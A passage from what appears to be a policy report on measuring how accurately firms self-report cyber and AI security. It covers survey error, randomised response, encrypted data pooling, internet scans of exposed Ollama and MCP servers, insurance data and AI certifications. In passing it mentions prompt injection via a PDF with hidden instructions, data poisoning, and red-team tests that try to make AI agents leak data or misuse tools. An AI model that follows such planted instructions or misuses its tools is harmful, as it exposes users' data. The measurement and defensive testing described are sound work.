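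A few researchers have checked what individuals say about their own security against records from their computers. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) followed 122 people for six weeks, collecting survey answers and data on their behaviour. For most behaviours, the answers had no detectable relationship with what people did. The exceptions were mostly tasks that require a specific, regular action. The researchers suggest that security is almost never people's main task at a computer, so they forget much of what they do about it.

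*Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found a more regular error. The researchers took 11 real update messages for programs such as Flash and Firefox, and obtained records of when 517,932 home computers installed those updates. They showed the same messages to 2,092 people and asked how soon they would update. The median answer was within a week, but the median computer took a few weeks. People asked to advise a friend recommended updating immediately, which suggests that they knew the right answer and didn't always follow it.

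The survey error did not run in a consistent direction for details, so readers cannot correct for it as easily. Computers installed one update more slowly when its message said a restart was necessary, but the survey answers showed no such effect. Respondents also exaggerated how consistent they were. A person's general habit of updating predicted their answer about a particular update much more strongly than it predicted what computers did.

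One limit of the study is that its computer records date from 2009 to 2013 and its survey from 2018. Another is that the survey asked what people would do, and a prediction is easier to get wrong than a report of past actions. *Evaluating the Information Security Awareness of Smartphone Users* (2019) compared self-reports with measured behaviour on phones and also found the reports unreliable.

Professionals make similar mistakes. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) describes an experiment in which IT workers judged the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Of the 55 who said that a certificate's expiry affected how much they trusted it, only 36 had opened the certificate to look. The other 19 may have been describing what they normally do, but they had not opened the certificate during the experiment.

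It is uncertain how far this applies to firms. A respondent at a firm can look up contracts, settings and logs, and somebody is likely to remember the decision to install a filter. But an IT manager reports on work done by colleagues and contractors, whereas an individual reports on their own behaviour. Redmiles and colleagues used data from home computers and tried to exclude corporate ones, so their figures can't be used to estimate the specificity of business surveys. Firms probably overstate good practice too, but none of these studies measures by how much.

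The 2017 study is probably more useful for judging which answers to believe. A manager who reviews the chatbot's alerts every Monday is likely to report that accurately, but may have no clear idea whether the firm "manages the risks" of AI.

### Protection that firms fail to report

Some errors make the reported figure too low. A chatbot vendor may filter every message for prompt injection without its customers noticing. Few firms in the 2024 survey mentioned built-in protection, though many of the respondents that bought ready-made products probably had some.

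The vendor's filter should count as the customer's practice if the survey is meant to show how many systems have protection, but not if it is meant to show how many firms have taken action. In the first case, a firm that answers no because it has never heard of the filter lowers the survey's sensitivity.

In the 2024 survey, 58% of firms used an outside IT provider to manage their cyber security. A provider may have restricted an AI tool's permissions without telling the office manager who took IFF's call, so the firm's answer may have left this out. Other firms answered no because they felt their general security covered AI, and some may have been right. A cautious security manager might also prefer not to describe the firm's defences over the phone, even if promised confidentiality.

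These omissions don't necessarily cancel out the exaggerations. After a rough correction for firm size, the 40% becomes 34%. If 95% of firms with AI-specific practices report them (sensitivity) and 80% of firms without them say they have none (specificity), a reported 34% means that about 19% of AI users have such practices. If firms instead overlook much of their protection but rarely claim what they lack, with sensitivity at 60% and specificity at 95%, the share is about 53%. Surveying more firms would not narrow this gap, because it comes from the assumed error rates.

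## Questions designed to test or encourage honest answers

Researchers can learn something about the accuracy of survey answers without inspecting firms. They can include questions that expose guessing, ask for details that are hard to make up, or give managers less reason to exaggerate. Wrong answers that managers sincerely believe are harder to address.

### Invented items

Researchers can catch guessing by asking about something that doesn't exist. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners. They described five real attacks and a made-up one, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated the relevance of each on a four-step scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", or said that they didn't know or didn't understand.

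The invented attack scored 0.26 on average, while the real ones scored between 1.71 and 2.37. Fatigue can't explain the gap, because the two attacks that came after the invented one in the questionnaire both scored 1.71. Participants who knew about attacks on machine learning rated the real attacks higher than other participants did, but not the invented one, so their knowledge doesn't seem to have made them worry about every attack.

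Some participants still rated the invented attack as highly relevant. They may have been careless, or they may have had a reason, since a training file in the pickle format could run a command that deletes a model. An invented item must be impossible for a positive answer to prove anything. The low average is also hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues also assigned a number to answers without a rating, and the scores are so spread out that this number must have been negative. Some of the low average may therefore come from people who didn't understand the description.

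The result suggests that most participants read the descriptions and didn't call every threat relevant. It is little evidence of whether they told the truth about their own firms' defences, because calling an attack relevant doesn't make anyone look good. To test that, a survey would need an invented *control*. Darktrace, for example, could have added "gradient quarantine" to its list of controls. If 8% of organisations had marked it, at least 8% would have been willing to claim a control they didn't have. The rate of false claims about real controls would probably be higher, because a manager can also mistake an ordinary firewall for an AI firewall, while no real control could be mistaken for gradient quarantine.

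### Asking for details

A manager can say yes to "Do you have practices to manage AI risks?" without knowing anything about them, but needs some knowledge to answer "Which product filters your chatbot's messages, and when did somebody last test it?" The manager could still make up a date, but that would be a definite lie rather than a loose reading of a vague word like "practices."

The 2025/2026 breaches survey included follow-up questions that test or encourage honest answers about ordinary security. Ipsos asked firms with a security policy when they had last reviewed it, and asked firms that had audited their vulnerabilities whether staff or an outside contractor had done the work. According to DSIT's published questionnaire, firms that reported AI practices got no follow-up question.

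For AI, researchers could ask for the name of the product, the date of the last test and a document the firm is willing to send. Wexcombe's IT manager could send the handbook page on least privilege but might have no test date. The researchers would then record a policy without evidence that it works, which is more accurate than a plain yes.

Follow-up questions can also distort the answers. A manager who notices that every yes leads to three more questions may start saying no to finish sooner, so it is better to ask all the yes-or-no questions first. The form of the answer can also affect the results. The World Bank lets managers state typical bribes as either a percentage of sales or an amount of money, and Clarke (2024), in *Estimating How Firm Characteristics Affect Corruption Using Enterprise Survey Data*, points out that this choice affects the result, although it shouldn't. A question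 about how many of a firm's AI systems have a control could have the same problem.

### Asking two people in the same firm

A survey could put the same question separately to two people in each firm, like the pairs that Kumar and colleagues interviewed, and measure how often they agree. Suppose 100 firms answer a question about whether they scan their training data for poisoning:

| | Data scientist says yes | Data scientist says no |
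|---|---|---|
| IT manager says yes | 25 | 20 |
| IT manager says no | 10 | 45 |

The two agree in 70 firms, but they would often agree even if both were guessing. With 45% of IT managers and 35% of data scientists saying yes, chance alone would produce agreement in 0.45 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.65 = 51.5% of firms. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.38.

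A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, when two researchers in the study by Grosse and colleagues sorted the same written answers into categories, their kappas ranged from 0.53 to 0.79.

The 30 disagreements are more informative than the kappa. If both people understood the question the same way, one person in each of those firms was wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 answers (15%) were false. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are true, because both people may be repeating the same handbook.

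Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI security. Recruitment would be difficult, since few businesses gave Ipsos even one interview. The firms willing to give two would probably be unusually well organised.

### Cognitive interviews

Cognitive interviews can reveal what a respondent means by "yes". If Wexcombe's IT manager says yes when asked whether the business has AI practices, the researcher might ask "What were you thinking of?" and learn that the manager was thinking of the handbook.

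Ipsos held eight test interviews in July 2025. Each lasted about 45 minutes, and participants received £50. The interviews led to changes in two of the AI questions. DSIT says that extra answer options were added to the question about AI practices to give more detail. The "may implement" answer was probably one of them.

Ipsos dropped another question, labelled AIDEFENCE, because the data would have been of limited use and the questionnaire was getting too long. The label suggests that it was about how firms defended their AI. If so, dropping it removed the survey's best way of checking the yes answers. Even vague answers would have shown how many respondents couldn't name their practices, as a similar question did in 2024, though they may be useless for a table of defences.

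The 22 pilot interviews in August averaged 23 minutes, one minute over the target, so any new question about AI would have had to replace something else.

Eight interviews can also miss a common misunderstanding. If one person in five misreads a question, the chance that none of the eight people interviewed does so is 0.8^8, or about 17%. For the three interviews with businesses, the chance is about 51%.

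### Randomised response

When people may be too embarrassed to answer honestly, a survey can hide what each answer means. Warner proposed one such method, randomised response, in 1965. Suppose researchers want to know how many firms run an AI system that nobody has tested for security. They ask each manager to toss two coins out of the interviewer's sight.

The manager tosses two coins out of the interviewer's sight. If both land tails, the manager says whether this statement is true: "Somebody has tested every AI system we run." Otherwise, the manager says whether the opposite is true: "We run an AI system that nobody has tested." The interviewer hears a yes or a no but doesn't know which statement it answers.

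The probability of getting the sensitive statement, p, is 0.75. If T is the true share of firms with an untested system, then

yes share = p × T + (1 − p) × (1 − T),

and solving for T gives

T = (yes share + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If 37.5% of managers say yes, the estimated share with an untested system is (0.375 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 25%. No individual manager has admitted anything, because only half of those who said yes have an untested system.

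This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 239 firms and a true share of 25%, a direct question has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 239), or about 2.8 percentage points. With randomised response it is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 239) / 0.5, or about 6.3 points. The survey would need five times as many firms, about 1,200, to match the precision of the direct question. A higher p would reduce the error, but it would also make each answer more revealing.

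Economists have used a simpler version to ask firms about corruption. Kraay and Murrell (2016), in *Misunderestimating Corruption*, analysed a World Bank survey of 1,000 firms in Peru. Managers tossed a coin before each question and were told to say yes if it landed heads and to answer honestly if it landed tails. At least half of the answers should therefore have been yes, even if every manager was innocent.

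Fewer than half of the managers said yes to each of the seven sensitive questions. Only 36.4% said yes when asked if they had deliberately withheld something they owed to suppliers or clients, so at least a quarter of those who tossed heads must have said no. They were less reluctant about harmless matters, and 72.7% said yes when asked if they had used the office telephone for personal business. After allowing for evasive answers, Kraay and Murrell estimated that corruption was about three times the 19% rate measured by a direct question. Jensen and Rahman, in *The silence of corruption*, also used randomised response and found that standard questions understate corruption among firms in Bangladesh.

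Randomised response does little to make people more honest. Kraay and Murrell cite a review of studies that checked answers against outside evidence, in which the method left 90% of the reticence found with ordinary face-to-face questions. It may be better at identifying evasive respondents. A manager who follows the coin would have to toss seven tails in a row to say no seven times. The chance of that is 1 in 128, so a manager who gives seven noes has probably ignored the coin at least once. *Does Respondent Reticence Affect the Results of Corruption Surveys?* reports that 13.1% of respondents in a survey of Nigerian firms were highly likely to be reticent.

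There seems to be no published use of the method for AI security. A survey that tried it would have to word its questions so that "yes" is the embarrassing answer, as in the example. If it asked whether a company has a firewall, the coin would make some people say "yes", but anyone who said "no" would still be revealing that they have none. The survey also couldn't ask follow-up questions without revealing the true answer. Nor would the method correct honest mistakes, such as a manager's false belief that the vendor tested the chatbot.

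### List experiments

In a list experiment, researchers divide firms into two groups at random. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "We have more than one office". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Each manager says only how many of the statements are true. If the averages are 1.90 and 2.15, the difference of 0.25 suggests that the sensitive statement is true of 25% of firms.

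Managers may find this method easier to follow than tossing coins, but it is even less precise. If 239 firms are split evenly and the number of true harmless statements has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 13.5 percentage points. A manager who counts all five statements as true has no privacy, because the total reveals the sensitive answer, so the harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same firm.

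### Pooling data that nobody can read

Cryptography can keep individual answers secret without adding random noise. Researchers at MIT built a system called SCRAM that does this. Each firm fills in a spreadsheet, for instance with a 1 if it has a control and a 0 if it doesn't, and encrypts it. SCRAM adds up the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The firms then use their secret keys together to decrypt only the total.

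MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* describes the system's first use, in 2020, with seven large companies and 50 security incidents. Every company said it blocked unauthorised ports, the channels through which outside programs can connect to a network. Yet attacks through such ports caused many of the most expensive losses. The companies had little reason to lie, since nobody could read their answers. More likely, they had blocked the ports on most machines but missed some.

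Because every company said yes, anyone who sees the total and knows which companies took part also knows each one's answer, despite the secrecy. Magrefty says in *Advancing SCRAM* that the system also keeps participation confidential, which helps with this problem.

In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 large American firms. Each firm rated how fully it had implemented 22 controls, reported its losses and named the controls that had failed in each incident. This allows a useful comparison between the controls a group of firms says it has and what goes wrong. But the data were thin, since an average loss of $145,000 per incident and an average annual loss of $9,280 per firm imply only about four incidents across the 25 firms in two and a half years.

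The researchers couldn't look at individual records to correct mistakes. They acknowledge that the data are still self-reported and that firms willing to take part are probably more careful than most. Several participants suspected this when the losses turned out smaller than they had expected.

Keeping answers secret removes much of the motive to mislead customers, regulators or competitors. But security managers still can't report tools they don't know about, such as an AI writing assistant that the marketing team signed up for. The 22 controls came from general American guidance, much of it on ransomware, but the same method could be used to add up answers about AI.

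### Language models in place of respondents

Security staff are busy and hard to recruit, so some researchers have tried having language models answer surveys in their place. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. They then instructed six language models to answer as experts with the same backgrounds, ten times each.

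The human experts often disagreed with one another. The models tended to give moderate answers that resembled general best practice, and they matched the experts poorly. The researchers also asked models to reproduce the results of annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. None of the models followed the year-to-year changes in the real answers, and because each gave nearly the same results every time it ran, running it more often would not remove the error.

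Six experts is a very small group, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old. Language models have also done better on other subjects. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3 answered as participants in an American election survey, and its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) treats models as informative about some questions but not others, so it recommends interviewing more people where the models do badly.

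Language models that simulate survey respondents are likely to do badly on questions about security practice, and newer models won't change that. Without access to the account settings, a model can't determine whether Wexcombe has restricted its chatbot's database account. At best, it could predict what the IT manager would say, including any exaggeration. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that synthetic answers must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

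Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using language models to test draft questionnaires. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes this use as already established. Before paying for cognitive interviews, Ipsos could put a draft to hundreds of simulated managers and fix the most obvious problems. But simulated respondents resemble one another too closely, so they would probably miss unusual readings, such as an office manager taking "AI practices" to mean using ChatGPT to check for phishing emails.

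## Checking claims with registers, scans and incident records

Outsiders can check some of a firm's claims without asking the firm, by looking for it in a register, scanning the internet for its systems, or waiting to see whether it reports a breach or claims on its insurance. Few of these sources cover AI security directly, so the fullest comparison available concerns ordinary security.

### Cyber Essentials in a survey and a register

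Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. Firms earn it through a verified self-assessment, and a higher level called Plus adds independent testing. In the 2025/2026 breaches survey, DSIT found that 5% of businesses said they had it. Britain has 1,417,730 private businesses with employees, so 5% is about 71,000. With DSIT's adjusted sample size of 1,376, the margin of error is

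1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,376) ≈ 1.2 percentage points,

and the survey implies between 55,000 and 87,000 certified businesses.

The government also counts the certificates. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), compiled by a security company, breaks down the official data by quarter and firm size. Its table totals 38,583 certificates for the year to June 2025, while the UK government separately reported 38,591. For the year to March 2025, the table totals 37,300, compared with 37,298 in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*.

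A certificate lasts 12 months, so the number issued over a year is roughly the number still valid at the end of it. On that basis, about 40,600 were valid at the end of September 2025 and 42,200 at the end of December. Ipsos's interviews from that time imply about 1.7 times as many.

This gap is easy to miss because an official figure almost exactly matches the bottom of the survey's range. Narayan (2025), a technology minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that there had been 54,678 live certifications in October. That figure appears to count Plus holders twice, because every Plus holder also has a standard certificate. Adding the two levels in CyberSmart's table gives 53,700 for September and 55,900 for December, on either side of the minister's figure.

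The gap also changes with the size of the firm and the year:

| | 2024/2025 survey | Certificates per 100 businesses, December 2024 | 2025/2026 survey | Certificates per 100 businesses, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 3% | 2.5 | 5% | 3.0 |
| 10–49 staff | 5% | 5.7 | 12% | 6.7 |
| 250 or more staff | 21% | 44 | 35% | 48 |

DSIT reports the rise from 3% to 5% as an increase in the share of businesses holding the certificate. Some of the rise is real, since the number of valid certificates grew by 18% in the year to December 2025. But the survey figure grew by about two thirds overall and more than doubled among small firms, so the survey alone makes the scheme appear to be spreading much faster than it is.

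### Why the two counts disagree

The wording of the survey question may be one cause of the gap between the survey and the register. A manager asked whether the firm "adheres to" Cyber Essentials can honestly say yes without a certificate, and 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas. Unless the question changed, though, the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the survey and the register nearly agreed a year earlier.

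Very few wrong answers would be enough. If 3% of businesses are certified and all of them say so, a specificity of 98% produces the survey's result:

3% + 2% × 97% ≈ 5%.

If one uncertified firm in 50 wrongly says yes, the reported share of certified firms rises by two thirds. A certificate has a name and an expiry date, so a question about it is one of the easier ones to answer correctly. Firms without "practices or processes" to manage AI risks probably wrongly say yes more often when asked whether they have them.

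The survey answers may also all be correct. If certified firms were 1.7 times as likely as others to take part, they would make up 5% of respondents. The totals can't distinguish this from false answers, but matching individual firms to their certificates could. IASME, which runs the scheme, says in its *Important Update* that its online platform will show every legal entity a certificate covers. With respondents' permission, Ipsos could look up each firm and calculate the answers' sensitivity and specificity directly.

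Expired certificates explain a smaller part of the gap. About 4,200 certificates seem to have lapsed without renewal in the year to September 2025, and some of those firms may still have said yes. Even if all of them did, they would account for only about a seventh of the gap.

The survey's 35% of large firms represents about 2,900 firms, but organisations of that size had 4,000 valid certificates on the register. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless Ipsos interviewed fewer than about 60 large firms. It is more likely that there are more certificates than certified firms. A large company can hold several for different networks, and CyberSmart divides all certificates by the number of private businesses, although public bodies and charities hold some of them. If companies' additional certificates and those held by public bodies and charities made up just over a quarter of the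 4,000, the survey and the register would agree. Some respondents in large firms may also not know that another department has a certificate.

A single certificate can also cover several companies in a group, so the count can understate how many companies are covered. Since April 2026, each of those companies has been able to buy its own copy of the certificate, so later counts may rise even if no new firm has been assessed.

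There seems to be no comparable register for AI security. ETSI's method for checking conformity with EN 304 223 could be the basis for one, but the register would have to list systems as well as firms. Otherwise Wexcombe could certify its chatbot, appear in the register and leave the fraud model unchecked.

### What internet scans can find

In an internet scan, a program sends a short message to many addresses and records which ones answer and how. Researchers have used scans to find AI models that anyone can use and AI tools that don't require a login. A related method searches web pages for leaked keys.

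Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned all public IPv4 addresses every day for a year to find installations of Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computers. Ollama has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the standard instructions for the container version open it to outside connections, so a developer can expose a model to the whole internet by copying a line from a tutorial.

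On the last day of the year-long scan, in February 2026, 16,059 addresses responded, compared with 152,137 over the whole year. A report could accurately cite either figure, though they differ almost tenfold. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, which suggests a short test, while 10% appeared on at least 90 days. A stranger who reaches an open server may be able to run its models at the owner's expense, and copy or delete them.

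The scans also recorded which version of Ollama each server was running. After one security fix came out in 2025, the share of servers with an older version fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. Most of this drop came from old servers disappearing and newer ones appearing. When Xu and colleagues followed individual addresses, they found that fewer than 3% of the outdated servers had been updated in place, both for this fix and for four others. Some owners may have updated by moving to a new server at a new address, which this method would miss.

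Other scans look for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to databases, email and other tools. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 28,715 candidate servers from two search engines for internet-connected devices and sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of the 7,973 that replied correctly, 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without logging in.

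The risk is probably smaller than the 41% suggests, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had mistakenly left without a login. Anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The researchers also tested the login process on 119 servers and found at least one flaw in every one. These servers weren't typical either. Strict company access controls kept the researchers from testing another 316, so the best-protected servers were the least likely to be in the results.

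These figures also go out of date quickly. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 464 MCP servers in one scan in July 2026 and found that 41.6% of them were gone three days later.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the front pages of about 10 million websites, saved in September 2025, for leaked keys to 14 online services. They checked with each service whether the keys still worked and found 1,748 working keys, including 181 for OpenAI on 256 websites. Across all 14 services, the keys had been public for an average of 12 months.

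The researchers wrote to the owners, and 53 acknowledged the problem. Of these, 39 hadn't known about it, so they would have honestly denied leaking any keys in a survey. One developer replied that the exposed keys could only read public files, then checked and found that they gave full access. Another had disguised the keys to avoid detection by scanning tools, and asked which disguise had failed. Scans can also be fooled, and firms have more reason to try once customers or insurers use the results.

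### What a scan can prove

Suppose Wexcombe tells its customers that all its AI systems require a login. A single Wexcombe model server that could be used without one would disprove this, but it is hard to show who owns a server. Xu and colleagues found no registered name for 57% of the addresses they studied, and most of the names they did find belonged to cloud and hosting companies, so any of those companies' customers could have been running the servers.

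Finding nothing proves much less. Suppose 30% of firms have an AI system without proper access control, and a scan would detect 5% of those firms, because most of the weak systems are on internal networks or a vendor's servers. The chance that a firm with a clean scan still has such a system is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 29%.

The clean scan lowers the estimated chance that the system is weak by one percentage point. If the scan could detect 80% of weak systems, the chance would fall to about 8%, so a buyer should ask what a scan could detect before relying on a clean result.

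*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) found only one open Ollama server at the IPv6 (newer-type) internet addresses it scanned, but these belonged mainly to routers and similar equipment, where few people would run a language model. The paper warns against concluding that such exposure is negligible on the rest of the IPv6 internet.

At Wexcombe, a scan could find the fraud model's server if the server responded directly to outside requests. It couldn't detect false invoices in the training data, the excessive permissions on the contractor's login or the marketing team's writing assistant.

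### Security ratings

Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell ratings based on this kind of outside evidence, and buyers and insurers use them to compare firms. In *Risky Business* (2019), Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, one of whom worked for Bitsight, used 3.2 billion of the company's measurements from 2015 to compare the security of nearly 37,000 organisations.

The ratings seem to carry some information. According to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), Bitsight says companies with its lowest scores are five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those with high scores. SecurityScorecard says companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those it grades A. Both figures come from the sellers, neither of which publishes its exact formula. The figures also compare the two ends of the scale, so they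 are little help in comparing two firms in the middle.

Insurance data give some outside support. *Gallagher Re study links cybersecurity gaps to higher insurance claims*, published by Insurance Business, reports that firms with weaker controls in Bitsight's data had more insurance claims. Bitsight's data included how quickly firms install updates and whether their websites use encryption properly.

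None of those signals measures AI security. A firm could maintain its website well, earn a high rating and still run a chatbot that can read every customer's record. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) notes that outside ratings miss many aspects of a company's internal security even for ordinary systems. A poor rating is a good reason to ask a supplier more questions, but a buyer still needs to ask about the supplier's AI when the rating is good.

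### Breach reports and incident databases

Breach reports come later but concern actual harm. If Wexcombe says its chatbot can't disclose other customers' records and then tells a regulator that it did, the claim was wrong. A firm with no reported breaches may have had some that it didn't notice or report. In the breaches survey, 40% of the businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business.

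*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) explains that companies have little incentive to report incidents, since the news may put off customers and investors. It cites research finding that recorded US data breaches rose substantially after states began to require notification. A rising count can therefore mean that reporting has improved.

Incident counts can also make careful firms look worse. Suppose two firms each suffer ten attacks and report 40% of those they notice. The firm that notices all ten will report four, while the firm that notices only five will report two. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, that simple correlations between security and harm can be spurious.

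Databases of AI incidents share these problems and have others. The OECD's monitor, for example, lists both the launch of Binance's AI trading service and the Vercel breach, so counting its entries doesn't give the number of breaches. Such databases also leave out firms that had no incidents, the comparison group missing from IBM's breach figures. They are more useful for learning how attacks happen than for estimating how many firms are protected.

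### Insurance claims

Insurers and brokers have what most researchers lack, which is a firm's answers about its security and a record of its losses. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published by an insurance broker in 2023, matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the broker calculated

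signal strength = share of "no" firms with an incident / share of "yes" firms with an incident.

A value of 2 means firms without the control had incidents twice as often as firms with it. The highest value, 5.58, was for software that automatically enforces secure settings on a firm's computers. But 96% of firms said they had it, so the result depends on the 4% that didn't, and those firms may have been careless in many other ways.

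The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, are more useful for judging self-reports. Firms that required it for remote logins did slightly better than others (a signal strength of 1.25), while those that required it for administrators (0.85) or for their most sensitive data (0.84) did slightly worse. Firms that said yes to all three questions had a signal strength of 1.44. Broad coverage was associated with fewer incidents, but a yes to one narrow question was a poor guide to a firm's risk.

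A later analysis, Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), supports this. It reports that each additional 25% of computers covered by intrusion-detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. An insurer that records only whether a firm has the software would not know what share of the firm's computers it covers.

False answers can also lower the signal strength. Suppose 600 firms have a control and 2% of them suffer an incident, while 400 lack it and 6% do. With honest answers, the signal strength is 3. If half of the 400 falsely say yes, the "yes" group has 24 incidents among 800 firms, or 3%, and the signal strength falls to 2. Firms have a reason to answer falsely, since those lacking key controls risked being refused cover, according to Marsh McLennan. A weak result can therefore mean that a control doesn't help, or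 that many firms only said they had it.

The British government relies on a much bigger number to support its Cyber Essentials scheme. In its *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speaker said certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and that this helps prove the scheme works. That is equivalent to a signal strength of 12.5, more than twice the highest Marsh McLennan found for any single control. The scheme's five controls could well do better together than any one alone, but firms that choose to get certified are probably more careful to begin with. The government can't easily check the figure against its own records. According to Narayan, it holds no data on whether certified organisations reported an incident in the past year.

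Reviews of this research have a similar bias towards what is easy to measure. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of which controls work. In its ranking, reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach came first, and installing updates quickly came second. Woods and Seymour have both worked with Coalition, a cyber insurer. The ranking is plausible, but outsiders can measure both of these controls by scanning, while they can't see others, such as the limits a firm puts on its chatbot's database account.

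None of the 12 controls that Marsh McLennan tracks is specific to AI. An insurer could add questions about AI to its forms, but it would need many clients to learn anything from the answers. If 1% of firms a year made a claim because of an attack on an AI system, 1,000 clients would produce about ten claims. If seven of those came from firms without a particular control and three from firms with it, the difference could easily be chance.

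## Audits, certificates and penalties for false statements

An inspector inside a firm can check permissions and settings that an internet scan can't reach. Inspections cost more than scans or surveys, and their value depends on who inspects and what they check.

### From a signed form to repeated testing

In a signed self-assessment, the firm checks itself and a senior person signs the result, so someone is accountable for a false statement. An outside assessor makes exaggeration harder, but many assessors only read documents that the firm supplies. Others test the systems, and a few keep testing after issuing a certificate.

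| Form of assurance | Who looks | At what | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed self-assessment | The firm | Whatever the firm chooses | Any level of a claim, but only on the firm's word |
| Document review | Outside assessor | Policies, screenshots and records | That a policy exists, and that a control is installed if the records are genuine |
| System test | Outside assessor | Live systems, usually a sample | That a control is installed and stops the attacks tried |
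| Continuous testing | Outside tester or software | The same systems, repeatedly | The same, with more recent evidence |

None of these can establish coverage unless the list of systems is complete.

The two levels of Cyber Essentials show what testing adds. For the standard certificate, a firm fills in a questionnaire, a senior person signs it and an assessor marks the answers. The assessor can reject an answer that breaks the rules, but doesn't examine the computers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also scans a sample of devices for missing updates and checks whether they block harmless test files that imitate malware. If a firm writes that all its laptops get urgent updates within two weeks, but one is three months behind, only the Plus assessment is likely to find the late one.

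The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* (2023) found that 65% of firms that had chosen the standard certificate saw no obvious need for the stricter one, Plus. The most common main reason for getting certified at all was that a public contract required it (34%), and a firm in that position has little reason to pay for more than the contract requires.

The evaluation also surveyed the companies that carry out the assessments. Of the 95 that replied, 36% had little or no confidence that different assessors apply the scheme consistently. Some may have been criticising their competitors unfairly, but they also know the work first-hand.

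Neither level tests for data poisoning or prompt injection.

### Certificates for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks that the firm has assessed the risks of its AI, made people responsible for them and followed its own procedures. The firm decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and can leave out suggested controls if it explains why. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. At Wexcombe, the auditor would read the policy on least privilege and might ask for proof that somebody reviews the chatbot's permissions, but wouldn't need to test the chatbot by uploading a PDF with hidden instructions. The certificate is therefore good evidence that a firm has policies, but weaker evidence that it has installed the controls.

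ETSI's method for assessing conformity with EN 304 223 is closer to security practice, because the standard is about security. Many of the standard's provisions require something an assessor can look up, such as a log, an inventory or a record of a test. An assessment could establish that these exist, and the inventory would help with coverage. It's much harder to see how an assessor could judge whether a system meets the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, because they would have to decide which attacks to try and how many times, and two assessors could easily decide differently.

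The entry level of STAR for AI, run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is a self-assessment. A supplier answers a long questionnaire about its AI controls and publishes the answers in a register. A customer or a former employee can then spot a false answer, which they couldn't do if the supplier sent the questionnaire privately to one buyer. But this level still relies on the supplier to answer truthfully. The next level also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

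AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, goes furthest towards testing whether controls work. It requires an audit and, at least every three months, technical tests in which testers try to make the agent leak data or misuse its tools. The company also arranges insurance for AI agents. This gives it a reason to want accurate tests, because insurers lose money on agents that fail, but also a reason to certify many customers.

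European law will require some of this. Article 15 of the EU AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The high-risk list includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not of motor or home insurance, so Wexcombe would probably fall outside it even if it were European. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval.

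Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security controls to work, which most certificates do not test. But for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it conforms. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and one that gives misleading information to the authorities risks up to €7.5 million or 1%. The Act therefore relies largely on self-assessment backed by penalties, an approach the US has tried for years with its defence contractors.

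### How American defence contractors scored themselves

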